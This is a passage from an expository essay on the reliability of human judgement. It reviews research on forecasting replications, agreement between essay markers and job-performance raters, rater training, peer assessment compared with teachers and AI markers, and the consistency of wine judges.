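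*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast 103 replications through prediction markets and surveys. The market forecasts were right 73% of the time and the survey forecasts 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. About half of the findings replicated, so both methods did much better than making the same guess every time. The forecasters were too optimistic, with market prices implying an average 63% chance of replication. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. In the markets, only three of the 31 findings predicted to fail replicated, while about a third of those predicted to succeed failed.

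The p-value in the original paper predicts replication nearly as well as the market does. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Among the 103 findings, 74% of those with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The market prices did contain some further information, since they had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.46 for the p-value rule. A separate team opened its market on the COVID-19 claims at prices based on p-values. Those opening prices were correct for 76% of the 29 COVID-19 claims, and the closing prices for 69%.

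This helps explain why Hoogeveen's participants improved when they learned the strength of the evidence. People can follow such a number without being able to design or run a study, just as the Lebanese chess players could have gained a great deal by trusting the strong adviser's rating.

Newer forecasts by researchers are consistent with this. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found that a prediction market and a survey each predicted 64% of the outcomes correctly, when 57% of the findings replicated. Researchers seem to be more accurate about the findings they consider most or least likely to replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 experiments would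 replicate, then replicated the 12 with the highest prices and the 12 with the lowest. Ten of the 12 highest-priced experiments replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced.

The table compares these results with the score from always giving the answer that turned out to be right more often. This is a demanding standard because nobody knew in advance which answer that would be.

| Forecasters | Findings | Same answer every time | Correct |
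|---|---|---|---|
| Lay individuals, description only | 27 | 52% | 59% |
| Lay individuals, told the strength of evidence | 27 | 52% | 67% |
| Lay crowd, original text without results | 89 | 60% | 40% |
| Beginners, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 66% | 69% |
| Experienced assessors, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 66% | 61% |
| Researchers' survey average, four projects | 103 | 50% | 66% |
| Researchers' markets, four projects | 103 | 50% | 73% |
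| Researchers' market or survey, classic findings | 28 | 57% | 64% |

The researchers' figures in the last three rows come from combining many people's forecasts, while Hoogeveen's are for individual lay people, so some of the researchers' apparent advantage is probably due to averaging. Researchers who have published a lot can also forecast poorly. In one survey that Marcoci and colleagues describe, cancer researchers with an average of about 90 papers each forecast whether five mouse studies would replicate. None did, and the researchers were right only 30% of the time about whether a replication would find a significant effect.

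### SCORE and automated forecasts

The largest test so far is SCORE, a programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. It began in 2019 and published its main results in April 2026. Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. repliCATS used the same kind of group discussion as the COVID-19 study, and Replication Markets used surveys and trading. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reported success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods.

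Those were each method's best results. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts against 37 replications and report median accuracies of 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups, whose results went as low as 59%. The two methods ranked claims equally well. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, either method would typically give the higher forecast to the one that replicated about 76% of the time. Unlike the percentage of correct answers, this figure doesn't rise just because most claims in the set replicate.

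SCORE also built three automated systems to assess replicability, and none was consistently effective. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems matched the spread of human forecasts moderately well but could not distinguish replicable claims from the others.

Later programs did better. In 2025, the Center for Open Science opened a public competition, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, and scored entries by their Brier score (average squared error). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round. All 15 did in the second, after the organisers released the first round's outcomes as training data. Only eight of 15 did in the third, which used just 41 claims, drawn from research on health behaviour.

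In the second round, about 78% of the claims the teams ranked in the top fifth replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. In the third round, the figures were 61% and 29%. The second-round gap is close to the one Holzmeister's social scientists achieved, but the claims were different. The results also cover only each team's best model, which the organisers could identify only after the outcomes were known.

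The Center for Open Science wrote in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* that models would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way to evaluate research. A forecaster would score almost exactly 0.20 by always giving a probability of either 72% or 28% and picking the right side 72% of the time, which is about as often as the researchers' markets were right.

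## How far do trained raters agree, and what does training change?

Unlike a forecast, which a replication can prove wrong, an essay's mark can't be checked against a later event. Researchers who study essay marking therefore usually ask first whether different readers give the same essay the same mark.

For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers did not try to make them agree, because they wanted to find out how educated people differ when left to themselves. There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones. No paper received fewer than five. The median correlation between two readers' grades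 was 0.31.

The spread of grades sounds worse than it is, because the number of different grades a paper receives rises with the number of readers. Even if the correlation between readers had been 0.7 and the grades had a standard deviation of two, a typical paper would still have received about six different grades from 53 readers.

The correlation of 0.31 is better evidence of how much the readers disagreed. If all they shared was some sense of a paper's quality, a typical reader's grades would correlate about 0.56 with that shared sense (the square root of 0.31). Averaging helps a great deal here. When two readers correlate r, the reliability of an average of n readers is

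n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r = 0.31, nine readers are enough for a reliability of 0.80.

Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or to the tastes of individual readers. In the rest, they found a core of agreement about general merit and five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists the qualities behind these schools as ideas, mechanics, organisation, wording and flavour. A reader who cares most about ideas and one who cares most about spelling can each grade consistently and still disagree about many papers.

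Readers in every field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with one another. This was true even of the writers and editors, who presumably wrote better than most of the other readers. The reason is probably that the teachers had marked more essays and their grades contained less random error, which would make those grades correlate better with anyone else's.

Readers from a single field may agree more closely. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 English essays, and only weak signs of separate schools of thought, which could have been due to chance.

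### Severity, halo and central tendency

A severe rater gives lower marks than other people for the same work. A rater shows halo when a general impression affects marks that should be separate, as when an essay with lively ideas also gets a high mark for its muddled organisation. Central tendency means keeping to the middle of the scale, for example by giving a 5 to essays that deserve a 2 or an 8.

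Severity does no harm to a ranking if one person marks every essay. It matters when different people mark different essays, because some students will have the bad luck to get a severe marker. Testing organisations often correct for this with a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the writer's ability and the rater's severity on the same scale. In a simple version,

log (chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = ability − severity − difficulty of step k

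Suppose a writer's ability is one unit above the difficulty of the step from 5 to 6. Between those two scores, a rater of average severity (0) will choose the 6 about 73% of the time. A rater with a severity of 1 will choose it 50% of the time, and one with a severity of −1 will choose it 88% of the time.

The model can separate severity from ability only if raters have marked some of the same essays. If Ann and Ben mark the same 20 essays and Ann's marks are lower, the difference can't be due to the writers. If Ben also shares some essays with Carla, the model can compare Ann with Carla, even though they share none. It then adjusts the results of students whom only Ann marked for her severity.

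The correction works well if Ann is equally severe with every essay. If she is severe only with essays that lack a clear structure, a single number can't describe her severity. The model may flag her marks as unpredictable, but it can't correct them. Like averaging, it can't correct a preference that all the raters share.

Differences in severity between raters persist. Eckes, writing about language tests, cites studies that found them even after training, and one that found them in groups of raters over three years. He also describes research in which raters accounted for an average of 49% of the variation in ratings when they had to make inferences, such as judging someone's overall achievement.

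Halo is harder to identify because people who are good at one part of a task are often good at the others, so a row of high marks may come from either a lazy rater or a good writer. *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy* pooled ten studies with 1,096 participants and compared the usual measures of rater error, including halo and leniency, with how accurate the ratings were. The average correlation was only 0.05, so these measures are almost no use for identifying accurate raters.

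### How far supervisors agree about their staff

Supervisors can watch an employee for months, while an essay marker sees a few pages. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) found in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* that two supervisors' overall ratings of the same person correlated at 0.52 on average. Supervisors agreed with each other more than the person's colleagues did, although colleagues often do the same job. Both supervisors and colleagues were also more consistent with their own ratings than with those of others in their group.

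The figure of 0.52 became standard, but it depended heavily on one study by Rothstein, which supplied about 10,000 of the 14,650 people rated. The people rated in that study were themselves supervisors, and managerial work seems harder to rate. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) used a method that stops large studies from dominating the result. Across 132 samples, it found an average reliability of 0.65, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees, and advised against using one figure for all jobs.

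Some of the earlier disagreement may also have come from comparing an employee's direct supervisor with a more senior manager who rarely saw the work. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, kept only the 22 samples in which both raters supervised the employee directly, and also found an average reliability of 0.65. The figure was 0.67 for ratings made for research and 0.60 for ratings that organisations made in their normal operations.

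Researchers also dispute whether such correlations measure reliability at all. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, argue that differences between raters are often systematic, so it is wrong to treat them as random error. For example, one supervisor may see an employee with customers while another sees her paperwork, and they may give different ratings that are both accurate. Schmidt et al. (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that this reasoning would rule out the traditional measurement models for job ratings and other measures in the field.

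The dispute matters in practice because psychologists use the figure to correct other results. If a hiring test correlates 0.30 with supervisors' ratings, they may divide that by the square root of the ratings' reliability to estimate the test's correlation with true performance. A reliability of 0.52 gives 0.42, while 0.65 gives 0.37, so the test looks better when supervisors agree less. *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization* (2014) criticises this practice and calls the reliabilities behind it "abjectly low".

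### Teaching people to rate

Rater-error training teaches people about halo, severity and similar errors, usually with examples, and tells them to avoid these. But raters who have learned that similar marks are suspicious may spread their marks out even when the person is good at everything. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to receive error training, training aimed directly at accuracy, both, or neither, and then had them rate people on videotape. Error training reduced halo but did not make the ratings more accurate. Accuracy training made them more accurate, and it worked better alone than combined with error training.

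Frame-of-reference training instead tries to give all raters the same idea of what good and bad work looks like. In a typical session, trainees learn which aspects of the job matter, rate an imaginary employee, and explain their ratings. The trainer then reveals the experts' ratings and leads a discussion of where the trainees differed. Essay markers calibrate in a similar way. They read essays that experienced markers have already scored, score some themselves, and compare their marks with the official ones until they can recognise, say, a typical 4.

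Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, reviewed the early studies, and Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, reviewed over four times as many. The first review found that frame-of-reference training raised accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations and the second by 0.50, according to Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters on the first figure, and about 69% on the second. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest gains on a measure of whether raters ranked people correctly on each aspect of the job.

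In most of these studies, accuracy means closeness to experts' ratings, and frame-of-reference training teaches people the experts' standards. The gains show that novices can quickly learn to apply someone else's standard, but not that the standard is a good one. This matters less when the researchers script the performance. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, for example, filmed an office worker who did well on three days and badly on two.

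Practice may account for part of the benefit of frame-of-reference training. *Rater training*, a study that separated the training's components, found that making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. According to the same study, weak control groups in earlier research made the training look more effective.

Training may also do less for people who already know the work well. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive frame-of-reference training or not before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, perhaps because surgeons already know what a good knot looks like, though a study this small could easily miss a modest improvement.

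### Novices and experienced raters with the same rubric

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998), eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters marked essays from an English placement test at UCLA, before and after training. They all used the same rubric (a list of marking criteria, usually with a description of each level), which covered content, rhetorical control and language.

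Before training, the inexperienced raters were more severe and less consistent than the experienced ones. Training narrowed the difference between the groups and made most raters more consistent, but raters still differed significantly in severity. Cushing Weigle concluded that training is better at making each rater's scores predictable than at making different raters give the same score.

Experience seems to have a similar effect. Davis (2014) notes that essay raters tend to become more consistent with themselves as they gain experience, but not necessarily with other raters. Self-consistency is still useful, because a Rasch model can correct for a rater who is always severe but not for one who is severe on some days and lenient on others.

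Novice raters can quickly catch up with experienced ones. Bijani and Khabiri (2018) studied 20 raters who scored 200 people's speaking tests, and found that training made raters less biased and more consistent, and helped the inexperienced ones more. In another comparison, on a standardised writing test, newly trained raters' scores were about as reliable as those of 16 very experienced raters, had a similar average and spread, and were related to other measures in much the same way. However, testing organisations often drop trainees who fail to match the official marks, so the newcomers who mark real tests may be better than average.

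### Choosing between two essays

Comparative judgement avoids the problem of severity altogether. Different judges choose between pairs of essays until each essay has been in perhaps 20 comparisons. For 100 essays, this takes 1,000 choices, compared with 4,950 for every possible pair. A statistical model then gives each essay the quality value that best explains all the choices. The model usually assumes that

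chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(B's quality − A's quality))

This is the Elo formula with different units, so an essay gets more credit for beating one that usually wins than for beating one that usually loses.

Researchers usually report how reliable the resulting scale is by comparing the likely errors in the essays' values with the spread of those values:

reliability = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the estimated values)

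Verhavert and colleagues reviewed many such exercises in 2019 and found that a reliability of 0.70 took about 10 to 14 comparisons per piece, and 0.90 took 26 to 37. These reliabilities are high partly because so many people read each piece. By the averaging formula above, the average of ordinary grades from 20 of Diederich's readers would also have a reliability of 0.90 if all 20 read every essay. Comparative judgement has a clearer advantage when each judge sees only some of the essays, because a judge's severity can't distort the results.

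Some systems save time by pairing essays that seem close in quality, because comparing two good essays is more informative than comparing a good one with a terrible one. Alastair Pollitt and others reported reliabilities of around 0.95 with this adaptive method. However, Tom Bramley showed with simulations in 2015 that adaptive pairing can produce high reliabilities even when judges choose at random.

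To see why, suppose that all the essays are equally good and the judges choose by tossing coins. A few essays will win their first four comparisons by luck. The system then pairs them with other lucky winners, and they win about half of their remaining comparisons. Their ratings stay high because their opponents are also rated highly. With random pairing, they would have won half of their later comparisons against average opponents, and their ratings would have fallen towards the average. Adaptive pairing therefore preserves the effect of early luck and spreads out the ratings, which raises the calculated reliability.

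A safer test is to split the judges into two groups, have each group rank the same essays independently, and correlate the two rankings. If the judges choose at random, the correlation will be close to zero no matter how the system pairs the essays.

### What a rubric gives the judge

Diederich later turned the findings of the 1961 study into a marking scale with eight criteria, each worth up to five points, and gave some criteria more weight than others. Such a scale gives a novice a substantial part of what an expert judge knows, because somebody with more experience has already decided what matters in an essay and how much.

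Some criteria take little skill to apply, such as whether an essay has a title or cites at least three sources. But a judge scoring the quality of the ideas must still recognise a good idea, and a description such as "original and well supported" won't help her much if she doesn't know the subject. Marked samples can supply some of what the description leaves out, because she can compare a new essay with one that experts scored highly.

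A rubric also leaves things out. When instructors at one university discussed how they judged students' writing, they named 89 distinct criteria. Some were about the student's circumstances, but 46 were about the writing itself, far more than any usable scale could list. An essay may be funny or unusually honest and get no credit for it. Students who know the rubric can also work on the listed features at the expense of everything else, and markers may then agree closely on the scores of essays that are dull to read.

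Haswell describes objections to Diederich's work, including Bob Broad's complaint that the 1961 study set out to simplify and standardise the evaluation of writing. He defends Diederich by arguing that the scale was meant to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, not to give a paper a single score. Two teachers who have given the same essay a 3 and an 8 can use that vocabulary to find out that one was marking the spelling and the other the argument.

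## How close do students' marks for one another come to the teacher's?

In peer assessment, students mark their classmates' work, usually on an assignment they have just done themselves. This tests fairly directly whether judging work requires the skill to produce it, because about half of the pieces a typical student marks are better than her own. Students' marks are compared with those of a teacher, who can presumably do the assignment better than any of them. Peer assessment can't show how well complete outsiders would judge, though, because every marker has taken the course and attempted the task.

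### How closely the marks agree

Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) pooled 48 studies and found an average correlation of 0.69 between students' marks and teachers'. *Peer assessment in the digital age* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies from 1999 onwards, when more students had begun marking on computers, and found a correlation of 0.63. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, a correlation of 0.63 means that students' and teachers' marks would put two random pieces in the same order about 72% of the time.

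Students agreed more closely with teachers when they gave one overall mark based on criteria they understood well than when they scored many separate aspects. Ashenafi (2015), in *Peer-assessment in higher education*, reports that agreement in Falchikov and Goldfinch's review also tended to be better when students had defined the criteria themselves. Li and colleagues found higher correlations when students had helped develop the criteria, and when they wrote comments as well as scores.

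The two reviews differ on whether more advanced students' marks agree better with the teacher's. Falchikov and Goldfinch found no clear difference between beginner and advanced courses, while Li and colleagues found higher correlations in graduate courses. Agreement also varied by subject. Van Meenen, Coertjens and colleagues report in *Peer overmarking and insufficient diagnosticity* that the average correlation in Li's review was only 0.33 in medical and clinical subjects, compared with 0.60 in the social sciences and arts.

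Some other results are surprising. Li and colleagues found closer agreement when marking was not anonymous, although teachers often use anonymity to prevent favouritism. Students may take more care when the person whose work they mark knows who marked it. In Falchikov and Goldfinch's review, agreement seemed to fall as more students marked each piece, although averaging should make it rise. Perhaps students try less hard when they are one of many markers. But these results compare different courses, and a course that drops anonymity probably differs from others in several ways.

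### When the teacher is the unreliable one

All these figures treat one teacher's mark as correct. Teachers also disagree among themselves, as Diederich's readers did, so students could judge perfectly and still fail to match the teacher. If the teacher's errors are unrelated to the students', the correction that psychologists use for job ratings applies here too:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the teacher's marks)

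The true correlation here is how well the students' marks would correlate with the average mark from a very large number of teachers. The reliability is the correlation between two teachers' marks for the same work. If that is 0.6, even a perfect judge's marks would correlate at only √0.6, or 0.77, with one teacher's. Dividing Li's 0.63 by 0.77 then gives a true correlation of 0.81.

| Correlation between two teachers | Highest possible correlation with one teacher | True correlation if the observed one is 0.63 |
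|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The objection is therefore sound, and students are probably better judges than the raw figures suggest. But the correction will be too large if the teachers' reliability is set too low. Using the 0.31 from Diederich's readers would give an estimated true correlation of 1.13, which is impossible. The teachers in the peer-assessment studies may have been more reliable than Diederich's readers, who had no common criteria.

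Students may also share some of the teacher's errors. After a term of lectures, they may know that the teacher dislikes long introductions and mark accordingly. Both students and teacher may give too much credit for a neat layout. Shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the formula then raises it further.

The students' mark that is compared with the teacher's is often an average of several students' marks, which usually correlates more strongly with the teacher's mark than a single student's does. Suppose that two teachers' marks correlate 0.6 with each other, that the average of four students' marks correlates 0.63 with a teacher's, and that any two students' marks correlate 0.3. A single student's marks would then correlate only about 0.43 with the teacher's, so four students together may be able to replace a second teacher in such a class, but one student can't.

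### Friends, rivals and polite markers

A student may know that an essay is weak and give it a high mark anyway. Van Meenen and colleagues list politeness, friendship and fear of retaliation among the reasons students mark more generously than staff. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015) report seeing students in their classrooms give every submission the maximum grade. If a course simply averages such marks, every student gets full marks and has no reason to complain.

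Students who compete for jobs or places have an incentive to mark one another down. In a survey of 549 students at an Indian technical institute, described in *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (2018), 49% expected their classmates to do this to improve their own rank, though they may have been too suspicious. Another problem is tit-for-tat behaviour, which was clear in the feedback students gave on CrowdGrader, a web-based peer-grading tool.

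None of this shows whether students can recognise good work. One way to find out is to make it harder for them to mark leniently, and a Belgian university did roughly that when it changed its method. Second-year medical students each wrote a one-page essay on an air pollutant. In 2017, 260 students scored their classmates' anonymous essays on nine criteria, each from 1 to 5, for a total of 9 to 45. About five classmates marked each essay. Van Meenen and colleagues compared the students' average marks with the teacher's on a random sample of 84 essays and found a correlation of only 0.26.

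The students used very little of the scale. About 85% of the essays had an average mark at one of the top three points. The teacher thought three of the 84 essays were substandard and gave them 9, 17 and 19. The students gave the same essays 28, 38 and 43, so none came close to failing. However, 28 was the lowest mark any of the 260 essays received, and 38 was among the ten lowest. The students apparently noticed that these two essays were worse than the rest but were unwilling to say how much worse.

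The next year's 230 students used comparative judgement instead. They read the same criteria but only had to say which of two essays was better, so they couldn't give every essay 45 out of 45 out of politeness. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.61 with the teacher's marks, and the three essays that the teacher considered substandard came at or near the bottom of the students' ranking.

The second group's essays also had about 11 readings each instead of five. By the averaging formula, the extra readings could have raised the correlation from 0.26 to about 0.4 at most, so they can't explain the whole difference. But the students were different and the teacher used a coarser scale in the second year, so this was not a proper experiment. Van Meenen and colleagues cite three other studies in which students' comparative judgements correlated with experts' marks at between 0.60 and 0.77.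 The highest correlation came from mathematics students who, according to Ashenafi, had no explicit criteria.

Teachers can also give students a reason to mark honestly. In one of the three schemes that de Alfaro and colleagues propose, the instructor grades a fraction of the submissions. If students don't know which ones the instructor will grade, and their own grade depends partly on how accurately they mark, they risk a lower grade by giving everybody the maximum.

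### Correcting for lenient and harsh students

Large online courses can't have staff mark everything, so they depend on peer assessment more than most courses do. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, analysed 63,199 marks from two runs of a Stanford course on human–computer interaction, in which students designed parts of a website. Four classmates marked each submission, and the median was the student's grade. By an earlier estimate, 43% of the submissions in the course received a grade more than 10 percentage points away from the staff's.

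In simple form, the model that Piech and colleagues fitted is

mark given = true score + marker's bias + random error

The bias is positive for a lenient marker and negative for a harsh one. The typical size of the random error also varies between markers and is small for a reliable one. Estimating Ann's bias requires the true scores of the work she marked, but estimating those scores requires the biases of the other people who marked it. The model therefore starts with rough guesses and repeatedly uses the scores to revise the biases and the biases to revise the scores.

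Suppose a submission gets marks of 84, 80, 70 and 66, with a median of 75. If the markers' other marks suggest biases of +10, +6, 0 and −2, the corrected marks are 74, 74, 70 and 68, which average 71.5. The actual model also gives more weight to reliable markers and moves each estimate a little towards the class average.

The best version of the model reduced the typical error by 33% in the first run of the course and 26% in the second. In the second run, the share of grades within 10 points of the true grade rose from 88% to 97%. Correcting for bias alone produced 95% of the improvement. Estimating each marker's reliability hardly helped, because with only four or five marks per assignment, it is hard to tell whether a marker was careless or was wrong by chance.

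But the "true" grade in these tests was the average mark from about 160 students. Piech and colleagues preferred this to the staff grade because they thought that differences between the two usually came from ambiguities in the rubric. The result therefore shows that the model can use four students' marks to predict the average mark of a much larger group, but not that the group was right. The model assumes that biases average out to zero, so it can't detect when the whole class is too generous.

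The same approach did worse when measured against teaching assistants' marks. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) found that such models did not improve on simple baselines. In that course, the students' random errors mattered more than their biases, and random errors are much harder to correct.

Piech and colleagues also found that students who did better on the assignment were generally somewhat more reliable at marking it, but the very best students were slightly less accurate than those who merely did very well. This exception may be due to measuring accuracy against classmates' marks. The best students gave the worst submissions lower marks than the rest of the class did. If they were seeing faults that most of their classmates missed, their lower marks would be counted as errors.

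The weakest students gave the best submissions marks that were too high, which would be surprising if they simply failed to recognise good work. They were also more generous in general, so the high marks may reflect their leniency more than their judgement. Across 113,169 reviews on CrowdGrader, the quality of a student's own work was only weakly related to how accurately she reviewed other people's. High scorers also marked better in Kruger and Dunning's 1999 grading study, but their advantage looks smaller here.

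Effort also matters. Piech and colleagues found that students who marked very quickly were unreliable and slightly too generous. For most assignments, the most accurate markers took about 20 minutes. Those who took much longer were less accurate, perhaps because they had trouble understanding the work.

### Students against AI markers

Since 2023, several studies have compared students' marks with those of AI systems, sometimes comparing both with the same teacher's marks. Usher and Faraon, in *Who Is the Most Accurate Evaluator?*, studied 184 undergraduates who designed questionnaires in groups of three or four in 2023–24 and 2024–25. Each student marked two other groups' projects on a six-part rubric, then had ChatGPT mark with the same rubric, using instructions from the lecturer. The students' marks correlated with the lecturer's at 0.48, and ChatGPT's at 0.24. The lecturer's marks averaged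 83, the students' 86 and ChatGPT's 91.

Usher and Faraon also divided the projects into three levels by the lecturer's mark. On the weakest projects, ChatGPT marked 14.2 points higher than the lecturer and the students marked 6.4 points higher. On the best, ChatGPT marked 2.5 points higher and the students 2.6 points lower. They conclude that ChatGPT had trouble identifying weak projects and that students were too strict with good ones.

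Much of this pattern is regression to the mean, as with the Dunning–Kruger effect, because neither ChatGPT nor the students agreed very closely with the lecturer. If the marks follow bell curves, we would expect from the overall averages and correlations alone that ChatGPT would be about 14 points too generous on the weakest projects and 2 points too generous on the best. Students would be about 6 points too generous on the weakest and 2 points too harsh on the best. These figures are very close to the real ones, so ChatGPT and the students may not treat weak or strong work in any special way.

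Among the weakest third of projects, the students' marks had a correlation of 0.51 with the lecturer's, while ChatGPT's had none. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why the students ranked these projects better than ChatGPT did. Among the best third, ChatGPT did slightly better than the students, at 0.40 against 0.30. But 184 students in groups of three or four can have produced only about 50 or 60 projects, so each third contained perhaps 20, and differences of this size are uncertain.

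Another comparison favoured the AI. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) compared GPT-4 with students and an instructor in large online science courses. The students were more lenient than the instructor in almost every case. When GPT-4 had only an example answer, its marks were no closer to the instructor's than the students' were, but with better instructions they were closer. Some of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how much information the AI had about what the instructor wanted. A group's questionnaire project may also be harder to mark than science writing with a model answer. Both studies used AI models that are now well behind the best ones.

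More recent research also found that AI markers tend to be generous. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports that the researchers did not think tools such as ChatGPT could reliably reproduce human judgement.

AI markers can also agree closely with students. In *Comparison of Generative AI and Peer Assessment in Essay Evaluation* (Tamura, 2025), five classmates and five AI models marked each of 117 research plans by Japanese undergraduates. Four of the models had correlations between 0.68 and 0.70 with the students' marks. In Usher and Faraon's study, by contrast, ChatGPT and the students hardly agreed (0.05). Tamura deliberately used the students' marks as the standard instead of a teacher's. The models may have agreed with the students because both recognised good plans, or because both gave higher marks to plans that were fluent and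 well organised.

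## How reliable are wine judges and art authenticators?

Students who mark each other's essays have at least attempted the assignment. Art authenticators, who decide whether a painting is by the artist it is attributed to, mostly don't paint. Wine competition panels are more mixed and may include winemakers, merchants, sommeliers and journalists.

### The same wine three times

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owned a small winery in California. He began to study competitions because his own wines won medals at some and nothing at others, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow* (2009). In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), he tested 65 to 70 judges a year at the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four tasted about 30 wines in one sitting.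 The judges did not know that some of the glasses held the same wine, poured three times from one bottle.

About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single award level (no award, bronze, silver or gold). Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

The stricter such a test is, the less likely a judge is to pass it by luck. A judge who picked one of the four results at random for each glass would give all three glasses the same result one time in 16. If results one step apart also counted as a match, that judge would pass about one time in three with one wine, but only about 1% of the time with four different wines. *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013) calculated the odds of passing by luck under several definitions of a match, then applied the test to a major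 competition. Few judges passed, and many of those who failed had long careers in the wine industry.

Pucilowski, the State Fair's chief judge for years, accepted in *Observations on Wine Judging* (2019) that he and his colleagues were not very consistent. He told other judges this after eight to ten years of live testing.

An Australian study seems more favorable to the judges. Gawel and Godden collected scores from 571 people who took an advanced wine-tasting course over a 15-year period (*Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters*, 2008). The tasters scored each wine out of 20, with unmarked duplicates among the wines. About two thirds of the tasters had a statistically significant relationship between their first and second scores for red wines, and about half did for whites. Most did not achieve this consistency by giving every wine nearly the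 same score.

But a statistically significant relationship can be far from a dependable one. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, reanalysed both studies with a measure called kappa, which in its basic form is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how consistently a judge repeats her awards, after correcting for luck. A judge who repeats 70% of them, when luck alone would produce 40%, has a kappa of 0.5. Hodgson used a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses, and proposed his own minimum of 0.7 for an expert. In each study, fewer than 30% of the judges reached it.

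Robert Ashton's 2012 review of research on experienced wine judges found an average correlation of about 0.50 between a judge's own repeated scores and about 0.34 between different judges' scores. Taken at face value, these figures mean that half of the variation in a typical judge's scores is noise that changes from one tasting to the next. About a third is opinion shared with other judges, and the remaining sixth is lasting personal taste, so judges disagree with each other largely because their own scores are inconsistent.

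Averaging several judges' scores works well against that sort of error. By the formula used earlier for essay readers, the average score of four such judges would have a reliability of 0.67. Gawel and Godden also found that panels of three scored red wines more consistently than individuals, though the improvement was less clear for whites.

### What a gold medal is worth

If panels are steadier than individual judges, competitions should at least partly agree about which wines are best, but Hodgson (2009) found hardly any agreement about gold medals across 13 American competitions. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold, but 84% of these winners also received no award at another competition.

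These two percentages are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. Suppose a wine has a 12% chance of gold at each competition, regardless of its quality. If it enters five, it has a 47% chance of winning at least one gold. Good judges would also give some wines mixed results, because a score near a medal cutoff can fall on either side.

The stronger evidence is that winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another. If scores at two competitions had a correlation of only 0.3, and each gave gold to its top 12%, a wine that won gold at one would have about a 24% chance of winning gold at the other. That is twice the usual rate, which should be easy to see in a sample of this size.

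Robert Small, who ran the Los Angeles County Fair's contest, called the conclusion "hogwash". Joe Roberts, a wine educator, objected that Hodgson had grouped well-run contests with bad ones, so a gold from a good contest could still mean something. Hodgson acknowledged that wineries might be sending different samples to different contests, but that can't explain the State Fair results, because those glasses came from one bottle. The entries may also have been too similar to tell apart reliably. Small's contest charged $75 per wine, and few wineries would pay that to enter their worst bottle. Judges who can sort entries of mixed quality may be nearly guessing when all the entries are good, as with the prize-winning essays imagined earlier.

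The rules also differ between competitions. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compared five of the largest international ones.

| Competition | Share of entries that win a medal | Medal for 90 points |
|---|---|---|
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | Silver |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | Gold |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | Silver |
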